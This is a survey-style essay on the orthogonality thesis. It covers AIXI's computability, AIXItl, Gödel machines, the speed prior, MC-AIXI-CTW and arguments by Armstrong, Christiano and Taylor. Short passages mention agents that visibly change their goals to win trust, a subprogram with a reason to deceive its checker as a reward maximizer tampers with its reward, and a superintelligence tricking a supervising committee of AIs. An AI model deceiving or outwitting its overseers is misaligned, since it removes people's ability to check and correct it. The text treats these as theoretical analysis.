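The goal should be a free parameter here in much the same way as in AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues define value as a discounted sum of the rewards in the agent's percepts, so as written the theory describes reward maximizers. But the hypotheses include every universe that a machine with the oracle can run, and this set doesn't depend on what the rewards are for. We could replace the reward with any computable rule that gives each step a utility between 0 and 1. The oracle could estimate the new sum as well as the old one, so the proof should carry over. Goals about unseen diamonds would still be as hard to specify as before.

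The theory has limits as a model of reflection. All the agents must consult the same oracle, which in effect settles their beliefs about each other in advance. Self-knowledge can also make false beliefs harder to correct, because an agent may treat its own unusual action as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead can get stuck permanently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this can happen to Self-AIXI under a universal prior, which disproves the conjecture that Self-AIXI's extra assumption fails only in exotic cases.

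Most importantly for orthogonality, they leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure. Everitt and colleagues' agent can rewrite its goal, and the embedded agent predicts a world that it is part of. Each result answers one version of the inevitabilist's claim, but neither covers an agent that does both.

### Goals that other agents can see

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails if other agents can see the agent's goal and respond to it. Miller and colleagues describe several cases in which an agent would then do better to change its goal.

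In one of them, Alice can be nice or mean to a machine. The machine promises to reward her if she is nice, but once she has been nice it has no reason to do so. Suppose Alice's niceness brings the machine 10 clips and rewarding her uses up 3. If the machine cares only about clips, Alice expects it to break its promise, so she is mean and it gets nothing. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking promises, Alice is nice, the machine rewards her, and it is left with 7 clips, so its original goal gives it a reason to make the change.

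The machine could get the same result by acting like a promise-keeper without becoming one, but only if Alice believed it would pay when the time came. If it could visibly bind itself to a policy, it would get its 7 clips without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues mention that the right theory of rational choice may matter in such cases, but they don't pursue the question.

An agent can also lose its original goal through a series of changes that each look sensible at the time. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The former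 paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by accepting the first change only with a rule that every later change must also be good by its original goal, although its ally might then have trusted it less.

In their most extreme case, Miller and colleagues consider many machines that have the same technology, compete for scarce resources and fail to coordinate. If machines die when they fall even slightly behind, each has to give up more of its original goal to influence the others. The survivors might all end up with almost the same utility function. They stress that this is only a possibility. The best goal may depend on the other agents' goals, as when aggressive agents do well among passive ones but badly among each other.

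These examples are convincing against strong orthogonality as Miller and colleagues define it, which covers every environment, but not against the claim that a capable paperclip maximizer is possible. The goal that agents share at the end of the competition would also be one that helps them survive, which is not what people hope for when they expect intelligence to improve an agent's values.

The examples raise a difficulty for Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which would be weakened if kind goals were easier to keep than others. Among people, a machine that visibly wants people to flourish would need to change less to win their trust than one that wants paperclips. But this advantage depends on the agents around the machine, since a kind machine among paperclip maximizers would be the one under pressure to change.

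### Whether self-reference rules out some goals

Another objection is that self-reference restricts which goals an agent can have. An agent that models itself has to represent its own goal and predict how it will act on that goal. There may be no consistent self-model for some goals, perhaps including paperclip maximization.

Some goals do cause trouble of this kind, such as goals that mention the agent's own intelligence, but predicting oneself does not seem to rule out ordinary goals. The existence proof for reflective oracles covers every machine that consults the oracle, whatever its goal, so maximizing paperclips leads to no contradiction that maximizing happiness avoids. The proof even covers an agent that tries to defy predictions about itself, much like the contrary machine above, because the oracle can make no definite prediction about what that agent will do.

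Agents can still run into problems when they reason about themselves. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* discusses what an agent should do if someone shows it a proof that it will take a certain action. If it always acts as such proofs predict, a spurious one can mislead it, but if it is willing to defy them, it faces other paradoxes. These problems arise from how the agent treats proofs, so changing its goal would not remove them.

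The objection is stronger for machines with limited computing power, which can't consult an oracle and have to keep their goals stable by cruder means. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to the view that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful bounded systems that reflect on themselves, though it is not his leading hypothesis. For example, a system that retrains parts of itself might be able to check only goals that are direct functions of its sense data. The constructions with oracles can't rule this out. But the surviving goals would not have to be kind. Such a system could check a goal like seeing as many paperclips as possible, but might be unable to check a concern for people's actual welfare.

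## Computable versions of universal agents

Neither AIXI nor the agents that consult reflective oracles can run on any computer. Several researchers have designed variants of AIXI that can, at least in principle. Each design gives up some of AIXI's generality, and most also narrow the range of goals the agent can have.

### Levels of computability

A question is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. Whether a given program ever halts is not computable, but it is computable in the limit. We can run the program, answer "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it halts. This answer is eventually right, but while it is "no" we can't tell whether it is final. Whether a program halts on every possible input is harder still, because no procedure reliably settles on the right answer, even if it can revise its answer along the way. Many computable questions, including the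 exhaustive planner's, are intractable.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out where AIXI falls on this scale. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the agent either has a fixed lifetime or discounts later rewards. Some entries in the table refer to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts.

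| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Computable in the limit | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Computable in the limit with a halting oracle | Computable in the limit |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Computable in the limit with a stronger oracle | Computable in the limit with a halting oracle |
| AIXI with discounting, revised definition | Computable in the limit with a halting oracle | Computable in the limit |

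The entries are upper bounds, so an agent may be easier to compute than listed. The first row also assumes that the environment never stops producing percepts and that a program can compute the discount. Under these assumptions, an agent only needs to look ahead until the remaining rewards hardly matter. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rewards after step 51 make up less than 0.5% of the total, so an agent allowed to fall 1% short can ignore them.

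Exact optimality is harder to compute because actions can tie. If two actions have equal values, the agent can keep refining its estimates without ever ruling out a tiny difference between them. An agent that accepts a small margin of error can stop comparing and pick either action, and this margin can shrink towards zero over time.

The two definitions of discounted AIXI differ in how they treat hypotheses that stop producing percepts. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end, while Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 before the environment stops, and another yields 0.01 in an environment that continues forever without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action, and the revised AIXI chooses the first. For some universal machines, the original version is not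 computable in the limit, even approximately.

No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, another program could run it to predict them. The second program could then act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what it predicts, and reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight *w*. As AIXI learns that its usual behaviour earns no reward, the value it expects falls below *w*. But this hypothesis alone makes deviating worth at least *w*, so AIXI would deviate and the prediction would be wrong. The proof does not depend on what the reward is for, so a benevolent AIXI would be as uncomputable as one that collects coins.

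Other universal agents have versions that are computable to a similar degree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version of BayesExp, which explores more than AIXI. This version is computable in the limit, and its average performance over time still approaches the best possible. The paper also shows that two agents that seek knowledge instead of reward have near-optimal versions that are computable in the limit when the horizon is finite.

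Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be computable in the limit, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. This requirement is weak because, although a program that approximates such an agent can offer a provisional action at any time, nobody can know how good that action is. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* concedes that the approximations to AIXI converge too slowly for direct practical use.

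### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl has a guarantee that holds after finite computation. It searches for the best program of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per cycle, rather than approximating AIXI's equation. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward from then on.

Without some check, a program could win every time by claiming an enormous reward. AIXItl therefore admits only programs that provably never claim more than their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture of hypotheses. The algorithm has a setup phase and then a loop:

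1. List every string of a chosen length and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such proofs.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. Change the remaining programs so that one that has not answered after *t* steps stops, claims 0 and outputs an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
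5. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept and repeat from step 4.

Suppose three programs remain after the setup. One selects the left lever and gives 40 units as a lower bound on the reward, another selects the right lever and gives 55, and a third selects the button and gives 10. AIXItl pulls the right lever because it has the highest bound. In the next cycle it may follow a different program.

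There are at most about 2^*l* programs, each running for up to *t* steps, so a cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. Even if *l* is only 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text, 2^*l* is about 1.3 × 10^30. If *t* is a billion steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 trillion years for one cycle, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

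The setup takes even longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs. With proofs of 1,000 bits, it takes on the order of 10^307 steps. *The New AI* calls the mathematical notation for such running times "somewhat misleading" because it leaves out constant factors, however large.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its own reward is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. The theorem compares these estimates, not the rewards the programs would earn. AIXItl would therefore choose a program that can justify an estimate of 55 over one that would earn 90 but can justify only 20. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, programs can find good actions without something like a justification, but he admits that such a justification may not provide a good estimate of reward.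 Switching programs can also cause trouble, as when one chess player has to take over another's half-finished plan.

Decryption shows how different AIXItl is from AIXI. To read messages encrypted with RSA, an agent needs the prime factors of a large public number. AIXI can easily find them because the number determines its factors and AIXI's computations take no time. AIXItl would need time to find them, and Hutter says that no practical setup time is long enough.

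AIXItl still allows other goals, but they enter through the definition of an honest claim, where a designer could replace "expected reward" with the expected value of another utility function. The surviving programs have proofs only about the old goal, so a new goal would require a new setup. Some goals would also need other changes. If all rewards were negative, for example, every honest claim would be negative, and a program that ran out of time would win with its default claim of 0. A designer could lower the default, but under the usual treatment of death, programs could no longer approximate the value of such a goal from below.

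Hutter raises a more general doubt about deriving a practical agent from a simple formula. Evolution may have stored information in our genes that guides human reasoning and would take far too long to recompute. If so, the formula would lack the most important part of intelligence. This possibility weakens the case for treating AIXItl as a first step towards an efficient agent, but it does not affect the existence of AIXItl.

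### The Gödel machine

AIXItl finds its proofs by brute force during setup and cannot replace that method with a better one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a machine that can replace any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than carrying on as before. When it finds both, the machine switches.

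The machine compares making a rewrite with carrying on, which includes continuing to search for other rewrites. It therefore rejects a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is worth more than waiting for whatever the proof searcher would find later.

The proof searcher gives more time to simpler proof-finding methods. In phase *i*, it runs a method with weight P for 2^*i* × P steps, if that is at least one step. A method with a weight of 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10 and about a million in phase 30. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than running the best method alone, but for a method 1,000 bits long the factor is about 2^1,000. The machine may later speed up its search if it can prove that the change is worthwhile.

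One of Schmidhuber's examples shows how much the result depends on the goal. A Gödel machine initially uses AIXItl to choose its actions, in a world where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof may show that it should abandon AIXItl's long setup and start pressing the lever. If nothing else brings reward, the machine may also delete its proof searcher, since further thinking would only waste time. A Gödel machine with an undemanding goal can therefore make itself stupid. This resembles Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid, except that the Gödel machine becomes stupid only as a means to reward.

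The design allows a very wide range of goals. *2006* (2007) describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", and Schmidhuber requires only that it be expressible in the formal language of the axioms. The function could be based on the worst case instead of the average, for example. It can also depend on the state of the environment and not just on the machine's inputs, so the machine could have a goal about unseen diamonds if its axioms defined diamonds and described the world containing them. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent behaves the same way.

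But the Gödel machine is weaker evidence than AIXItl that a capable agent exists for each goal. The optimality theorem applies to every rewrite the machine makes, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will make any. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never find the proof it needs, so it keeps its initial program forever. He thinks this should not worry us, because people could not do much about an improvement whose value nobody can prove either. But engineers often adopt unproven improvements because they work in tests. Schmidhuber allows for axioms about probabilities, which would help the machine do something similar, but its ability would still depend on how good those axioms are.

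### The speed prior

Another way to make AIXI computable is to change its prior. The universal prior penalizes hypotheses for their length but not for their running time, so a short program that needs a trillion years per percept can have a high weight. Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) assigns low probability to environments that are hard to compute by any method. Roughly, doubling the time needed to compute an environment halves its probability. A program that takes a billion steps has about a thousandth of the weight of an equally long one that takes a million.

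An agent with the speed prior can ignore very slow programs because their total weight is small, so a computable method can make near-optimal predictions. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots. The robot's reward is proportional to how long it survives, and its axioms include the speed prior.

The speed prior doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning, since the agent still has to compare its possible futures. It could also distort goals about the external world. A program that leaves out the inside of a distant planet runs faster than one that simulates it, so an agent that cared about diamonds there might assign too much probability to worlds without them. Goals about what the agent observes are less vulnerable to this problem, because every hypothesis has to produce the agent's percepts.

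### Context trees and sampled search

Joel Veness and colleagues ran an approximation of AIXI on ordinary computers in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both of the parts that make AIXI impossible to run. It replaces the set of all programs with context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it. The method averages the predictions of a large family of models, one of which might look only at the last bit and another at the last three. Its running time grows only in proportion to the maximum number of bits a model can look at.

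The agent also replaces the full tree search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more samples on promising actions. An agent that chooses among four directions on a grid and plans 12 moves ahead has about 17 million possible action sequences. Kim and Lee ran the agent with only 40 sampled futures per decision.

Kim and Lee describe three of the games from the 2011 study. In the grid game, the agent has to reach a goal square on a 4-by-4 board. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards, in which players can bluff. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again after winning with rock and otherwise plays at random.

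An agent that plans can exploit the opponent's habit. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, every choice averages 0 against a random move. But an agent that plays scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and it can then play paper and win for certain. This strategy averages one certain win every four rounds, or 0.25 per round, the best possible score. According to Kim and Lee, MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three games optimally if it has enough computing power.

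Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI, their agent without a model of its environment. This version, AIQI-CTW, uses context tree weighting to predict its returns and doesn't search. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on the three games, repeating each test with eight random seeds.

| Setting | MC-AIXI-CTW | AIQI-CTW |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Observations and rewards | Returns |
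| Futures sampled per decision | 200, or 40 on the grid | None |
| Steps played | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps spent learning | 5,000 | 100,000 |

AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three games relative to the computing time it used. Kim and Lee had shortened the runs and reduced the number of samples on the grid to keep the running time manageable, and they say that MC-AIXI-CTW needs orders of magnitude more computing to play optimally. The comparison also favors an agent that decides quickly, because playing a simulated game uses almost no resources and mistakes do no damage. A robot whose mistakes broke things might do better to think longer and act less. Kim and Lee also left out the buffer between predictions that their optimality proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover the agent they tested.

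Both agents learned three different tasks with the same code, but neither is universal. Their context trees used only the last 32 bits in rock-paper-scissors, 42 in poker and 96 on the grid, so the agents could not learn a pattern that depended on earlier bits.

### What each design demands of the goal

| Design | Bounded? | Computable? | Observable? | Paid at each step? | Open to proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
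| Near-optimal AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIXItl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gödel machine | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes |
| AIXI with a speed prior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Yes | Yes, and quickly | Yes | Yes, within a few steps | No |
| AIQI-CTW | Yes, and rounded | Yes, and quickly | Yes | Yes, within a few steps | No |

A goal is "rewarded at each step" if it reaches the agent as a series of rewards, some of which may be zero. The Gödel machine doesn't need to compute its utility function, because it only has to prove that one option is better than another. But its goal must have a well-defined expected value for that comparison to make sense.

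A designer could reward an agent at each step for the number of clips on a display, up to a maximum of 100. This goal meets every requirement in the table if the designer scales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and describes the goal in formal axioms. Without the maximum, only the Gödel machine might work with this goal. The Gödel machine is also the only candidate for a goal about unseen diamonds, but it would need axioms that nobody knows how to write for the real world.

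The time limits exclude more goals in practice than the table suggests. In Kim and Lee's tests, the agents looked 4 steps ahead in rock-paper-scissors, 2 in poker and 12 on the grid. An agent whose only reward comes at the end of a thousand-step task would predict zero reward from every action until the last few steps, so it would have no reason to prepare. A designer could add smaller rewards for progress, but the agent would then pursue those instead.

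Some of these requirements are specific to the published designs and may not be essential. For example, MC-AIXI-CTW predicts observations, so a designer could replace its reward with another function that is quick to compute from those predictions. AIQI-CTW doesn't allow this because it predicts only returns.

The computable versions therefore mostly cover bounded rewards for things the agent can observe, not every utility function. A point for each recovered patient on a hospital chart has the same form as a point for each paperclip on a display. The table does not show whether an efficient agent could pursue both goals equally well.

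### Large pretrained predictors

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say that brute-force versions of these approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence, which makes them more interesting in theory than in practice. They add that more sophisticated versions, such as Veness and colleagues' agent, are still an active area of research.

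They conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation AIXItl needs per cycle, so tenfold growth would allow about 3.3 more bits a year. After ten years, AIXItl could consider programs only about 33 bits longer, or about four characters of text.

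Genewein and colleagues see more promise in large models that learn to predict text and other data. They rely partly on Self-AIXI and AIQI, which suggest that a universal agent can work mostly by prediction. Developers train large models to minimize log loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what came next. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the correct continuation a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability was 1/8. Minimizing the total loss is equivalent to compressing the data as much as possible.

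This kind of training can teach a model to reason like a Bayesian without anyone programming Bayes' rule. Suppose the training data contain records of many two-lever machines, and the left lever drops the coin in 80% of them. Before the first pull, a model that assigns the left lever a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that assigns 0.5 and about 1.34 bits for one that assigns 0.99. After one pull reveals the type of machine, a model that becomes certain has the lowest loss. The best model therefore starts with the right prior and updates it correctly, as AIXI did with the same machine.

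With enough data and a large enough model, this method could in principle approach the universal predictor. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing pretraining on internet-scale data as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression. The choice of training data would then play much the same role as the choice of universal machine, since both determine the probabilities the predictor assigns before it observes anything about its current situation.

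They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. The theory assumes that the model is expressive enough and that training finds good settings for it. They note that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. They also say that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine.

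To turn a predictor into an agent with a goal, developers could follow AIXI's example and add a separate planner that uses the model's predictions to maximize an explicit utility function. They could then replace that function without retraining the model. Developers also fine-tune models with rewards, but this changes the same network that stores the model's knowledge, so they can't simply replace one goal with another. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far fine-tuned models learn to make decisions implicitly, and how closely the software that developers build around models resembles AIXI's planner.

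## Whether every goal has an efficient agent

The computable versions of universal agents devised so far are either far too slow to run or too narrow to count as generally intelligent. Armstrong tries to get from unlimited agents to practical ones by argument instead of engineering. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with the same impossible resources, whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the designer's goal G. The designer would make the most effective agent that our world allows, and Armstrong concludes that this would be the capable real-world agent the thesis calls for. He thinks the argument holds even though nobody could build the designer, because anything it could design could exist.

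He then lists what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. For some goal G:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm has goal G.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a great deal of knowledge about AI.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
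5. The same is true of every possible alien society.
6. No course of reinforcement learning would train an efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure would produce one.

The society in the third item doesn't have to like G. In a footnote, Armstrong suggests that a powerful, truthful being could promise the society great rewards for success and destruction for failure, and assure it that nobody would ever run the finished program.

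Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. But he also says the later items follow from the first and only illustrate its strength, so the list adds no independent evidence. Someone who denies the thesis needs only one such goal and can choose which one to defend. A commenter on Armstrong's draft replied that people who deny the thesis think most goals are inconsistent in the same way as wanting to be stupid, only less obviously, and that all seven items then follow immediately. The commenter added that human societies would accept very few goals as long-term goals, which makes the fourth item a poor example to use in support of the thesis. Societies would accept more goals under threat, but a society that makes paperclips under threat has survival as its final goal and makes paperclips only as a means to it.

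### The best program within a budget

Suppose a machine can run programs of at most *l* bits for at most *t* steps per decision. There are fewer than 2^(*l*+1) such programs. For a goal G with bounded utility and a fixed prior, let V(*p*, G) be the expected utility when program *p* chooses the actions. A program that runs out of time takes some default action. Then

V_b(G) = max V(*p*, G), over programs *p* within the budget *b*.

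This maximum exists because any finite list of numbers has a largest member. So every goal has a best program for each budget, and Armstrong's designer could find it.

But the best program within a budget may still perform badly, depending on its goal. A 100-byte program can resign a chess game on the first move perfectly, but the best 100-byte program for winning at chess will almost certainly play badly, even if a perfect designer wrote it. The designer in the thought experiment is sure to produce an agent that no other agent within the budget can beat. Armstrong needs that agent to be highly intelligent, which doesn't follow from its being the best within the budget.

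If G is continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, then for any margin of error there is a step after which the rest of the history changes the utility by less than that margin. A program could store a table with a good action for every series of percepts up to that step, so a large enough finite budget lets an agent do as nearly as well as the unlimited one as we like. But even in the small world with 10 percepts and 20 steps, the table would need about 10^19 entries, and no theorem guarantees that a shorter program would do as well.

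The unlimited agents therefore show that a large enough budget exists for each of these goals. They don't guarantee any minimum level of performance for an agent whose budget fits inside our universe, and they don't show that two goals need similar budgets.

### Paid agents and agents that want the goal itself

Armstrong's argument also needs the premise that the content of a goal makes no difference to how efficient an agent can be, once we allow for how hard the goal is to achieve. This is roughly the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

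Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips suggests how to measure that allowance. We can look at "hired agents", which want something else and make paperclips because they expect payment.

Part of the premise is then trivial. A hired agent that makes a million clips within a given resource limit is itself a program within that limit, so the best program for making clips within it must do at least as well in the same circumstances. The open question is whether an agent that wants clips for their own sake can match the hired one, which stops working when it no longer expects to be paid.

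In his draft, Armstrong offers a way to close this gap. A person with a gun to their head will pursue almost any intermediate goal, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one program. One part would check progress towards G and punish or erase the rest if progress fell short. The checking part wouldn't have to be clever, since it would only have to recognize success.

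If this worked, the only extra resources needed to pursue any measurable goal would be those used by the checker, which might be small. But the clever part would have a reason to deceive the checker, just as a reward maximizer has a reason to tamper with its reward. Armstrong also describes a committee of human-level AIs that supervises a superintelligence, but admits this fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. His proposal is therefore decent evidence for agents of roughly human ability, but much weaker for those far above it.

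Reasoning from hired agents to agents with final goals also assumes that a goal doesn't interfere with thinking. An unfinished passage on Arbital points out that an agent with limited resources has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to use computing power on, and that these choices seem to depend on what it wants. In response, the passage appeals to the idea that very different goals make many of the same intermediate steps worthwhile. This is plausible for knowledge of physics and economics, which is useful for nearly every goal, but less obvious for the more specialized knowledge that a particular goal requires.

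### Who has to explain the difference

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the burden of proof falls on those who deny the thesis. He starts from the self-modifying agents with doubly exponential running times. Someone who thinks that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life has to claim that researchers could make these algorithms realistically efficient for the question "Which policies protect all sapient life?" but never for "Which policies lead to the most paperclips?" They may also have to revise the claim each time someone invents a faster algorithm.

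This is a good argument against that opponent. Answering either question requires predicting consequences, and the question about paperclips looks easier. Christiano, discussing the entry on Arbital, said that if orthogonality fails, he thinks it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

The argument is less effective against someone who thinks only that some goals take more computation to pursue than others. Faster algorithms usually exploit some regularity in the problem, and the utility function is part of the problem, as with the planner that can merge branches only for some goals. We should therefore expect an agent's efficiency to depend on its goal. Another commenter on Armstrong's draft argued that any consideration nobody has thought of yet could favour one goal over another, and that the next consideration is very unlikely to cancel that advantage exactly.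 This is a reason to doubt that all goals take exactly the same amount of computation, but it doesn't suggest that the differences are large.

In the draft, Armstrong put the burden of proof on opponents of the thesis. He wrote that we can treat the theoretical case as established until someone names a goal that satisfies his list and gives strong arguments for it. He left this sentence out of the published discussion. A commenter had already put the burden in the same place for a different reason. The commenter argued that the claim needing defense is that we can infer something about an agent's goals from its superintelligence, and that naming the opposite claim and arguing for it only makes its defenders look as though they had something to prove.

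Who has the burden of proof seems to depend on the conclusion. Someone who says we can relax because a brilliant machine is bound to be kind must justify that claim, and we can reject it without proving that such a machine could have a goal like making paperclips. The claim that every tractable goal has an efficient agent also needs justification, because it is universal. Geraschenko worried that people switch between a version of the thesis that is true but useless and one that is useful but implausible. Armstrong partly avoids this by making a weaker claim about agents we could build, which is that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. He thinks this keeps nearly all the practical implications.

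The two sides also differ in how confident they are in the thesis. Christiano called a 99% probability "clearly crazy" if the thesis requires efficiency. If 50% efficiency were enough, he still thought 99% was much too high, but he would call the thesis at least "very likely". Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't chosen 99% lightly.

### Christiano's candidates for an extra cost

The claim that Christiano doubts whether every tractable goal can stay stable comes secondhand from Arbital. In his own comments there, he describes several possible ways a goal could make an agent less efficient, but he thinks our general ignorance is a better reason for doubt than any of them.

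One is internal competition. A powerful agent may contain many processes, and may need constant effort to stop the ones that are good at spreading themselves from taking over. An agent with simple values could save some of this effort by letting its character drift. Christiano grants that competent behaviour may require the effort anyway, in which case every capable agent would have to make it, whatever its goal.

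Some useful algorithms may also be built around optimizing what the agent perceives, and redirecting them to anything else may take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. If that fraction is below 5%, the agent would still pass Yudkowsky's test, which requires a paperclip maximizer to be about 95% as efficient as its rivals. Arbital reports a more radical view, that goals about the outside world may not survive retraining at all. People are a partial counterexample, since they learn everything through their senses and still care about things they will never perceive. But they don't show that such concern can survive in a far more capable mind that keeps rebuilding itself.

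Christiano also considers how much storage a goal needs. Suppose an agent devotes 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal. On a machine with a terabyte, that is about a thousand bytes, which limits how precisely the goal can guide behaviour. A complicated goal would need more. The agent could refer to it indirectly, as in "whatever is written in that envelope", but the reference might still be longer than the simplest goals. This seems right, but the extra storage is small and arguably due to the goal itself, so the strong form can allow for it.

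Christiano also estimates how much a small handicap would matter in a race between two projects. If their productivity varies at random with a standard deviation of about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive one. He calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He still prefers a stricter standard, because it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

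These losses of efficiency would do little to support the inevitabilist's case, because they affect goals that are complicated or about the outside world, and promoting human welfare is a goal of both kinds.

### The Obliqueness Thesis

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* questions whether a bounded mind has a separate goal at all. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, and greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same.

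She first objects that exact maximization of expected utility is intractable in a complex world, so anyone who starts from such a maximizer has already assumed extreme intelligence. Real agents start with muddled preferences, which tend to become more coherent as they become more capable. This is a fair objection to using AIXI as evidence about efficiency. But coherence restricts only how preferences fit together, so a coherent agent can still want paperclips.

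Taylor also reads the strong form as a claim that the program for an agent with a given intelligence and goal should be about as long as the program for the intelligence plus the description of the goal, plus a constant. She expects some combinations to be shorter, because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that pursues it. For example, a mind built to look for algebraic structures could describe goals about those structures in less code. The saving can't be much more than the length of the goal's description, so for a simple goal it is tiny compared with the rest of the program. This comparison of lengths doesn't establish how long the program would take to run.

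Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one commuter thinks rain is as likely as not. Another puts the odds of rain at two to one but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. They always make the same choices, because the two differences cancel. If behaviour can't separate beliefs from values, Taylor doubts that intelligence can change beliefs without changing values too. She considers this weaker than her argument about ideal agents, and it does seem weak where evidence is available. The difference in beliefs goes unnoticed only when nobody can check them. In this case, a record of the weather would show that the second commuter predicts rain too often.

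Her main model of a bounded reasoner is logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It simulates a betting market among a growing number of programs and settles the bets with a theorem prover. The prover will never decide some statements, and the probabilities of those statements can end up almost anywhere, so they are free in much the way a goal is. But the method keeps revising them to fit the other probabilities it assigns, and it is hard to know in advance which statements the prover will never decide. If a designer adds new symbols to stand for the agent's utilities, the agent's judgements about those symbols will also change as it thinks.

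A defender could answer that the designer should define the utility instead of leaving it to the market. If utility is the number of gliders in the Game of Life after a million steps, more thinking will change the agent's estimate of that number but not what it is estimating. This works only for goals that someone can define in terms the agent will keep using. Taylor is sceptical about other goals. She thinks paperclips seem most relevant to minds of around human intelligence, and that the concept becomes less natural as a mind's picture of the world improves.

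*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns this into a claim about efficiency. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that such an agent would have to keep translating between physical reality and a human-scale concept of a paperclip. The essay calls the extra computation a compute penalty. It is reasonable to expect such a penalty, but the essay doesn't estimate its size. An agent that cared about people would have to translate too, and "person" is a harder concept than "paperclip". The essay accepts this consequence, since it predicts that agents that value intelligence itself will have the advantage.

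*Orthogonality is expensive* summarizes an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would need prohibitive resources, because specialized systems can exploit patterns that recur in their own tasks. On this view, architectures trade flexibility about goals against efficiency to different degrees, with full orthogonality at one extreme. The argument counts against a single system that can pursue every goal efficiently, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal have an efficient agent, which could be specialized for that goal.

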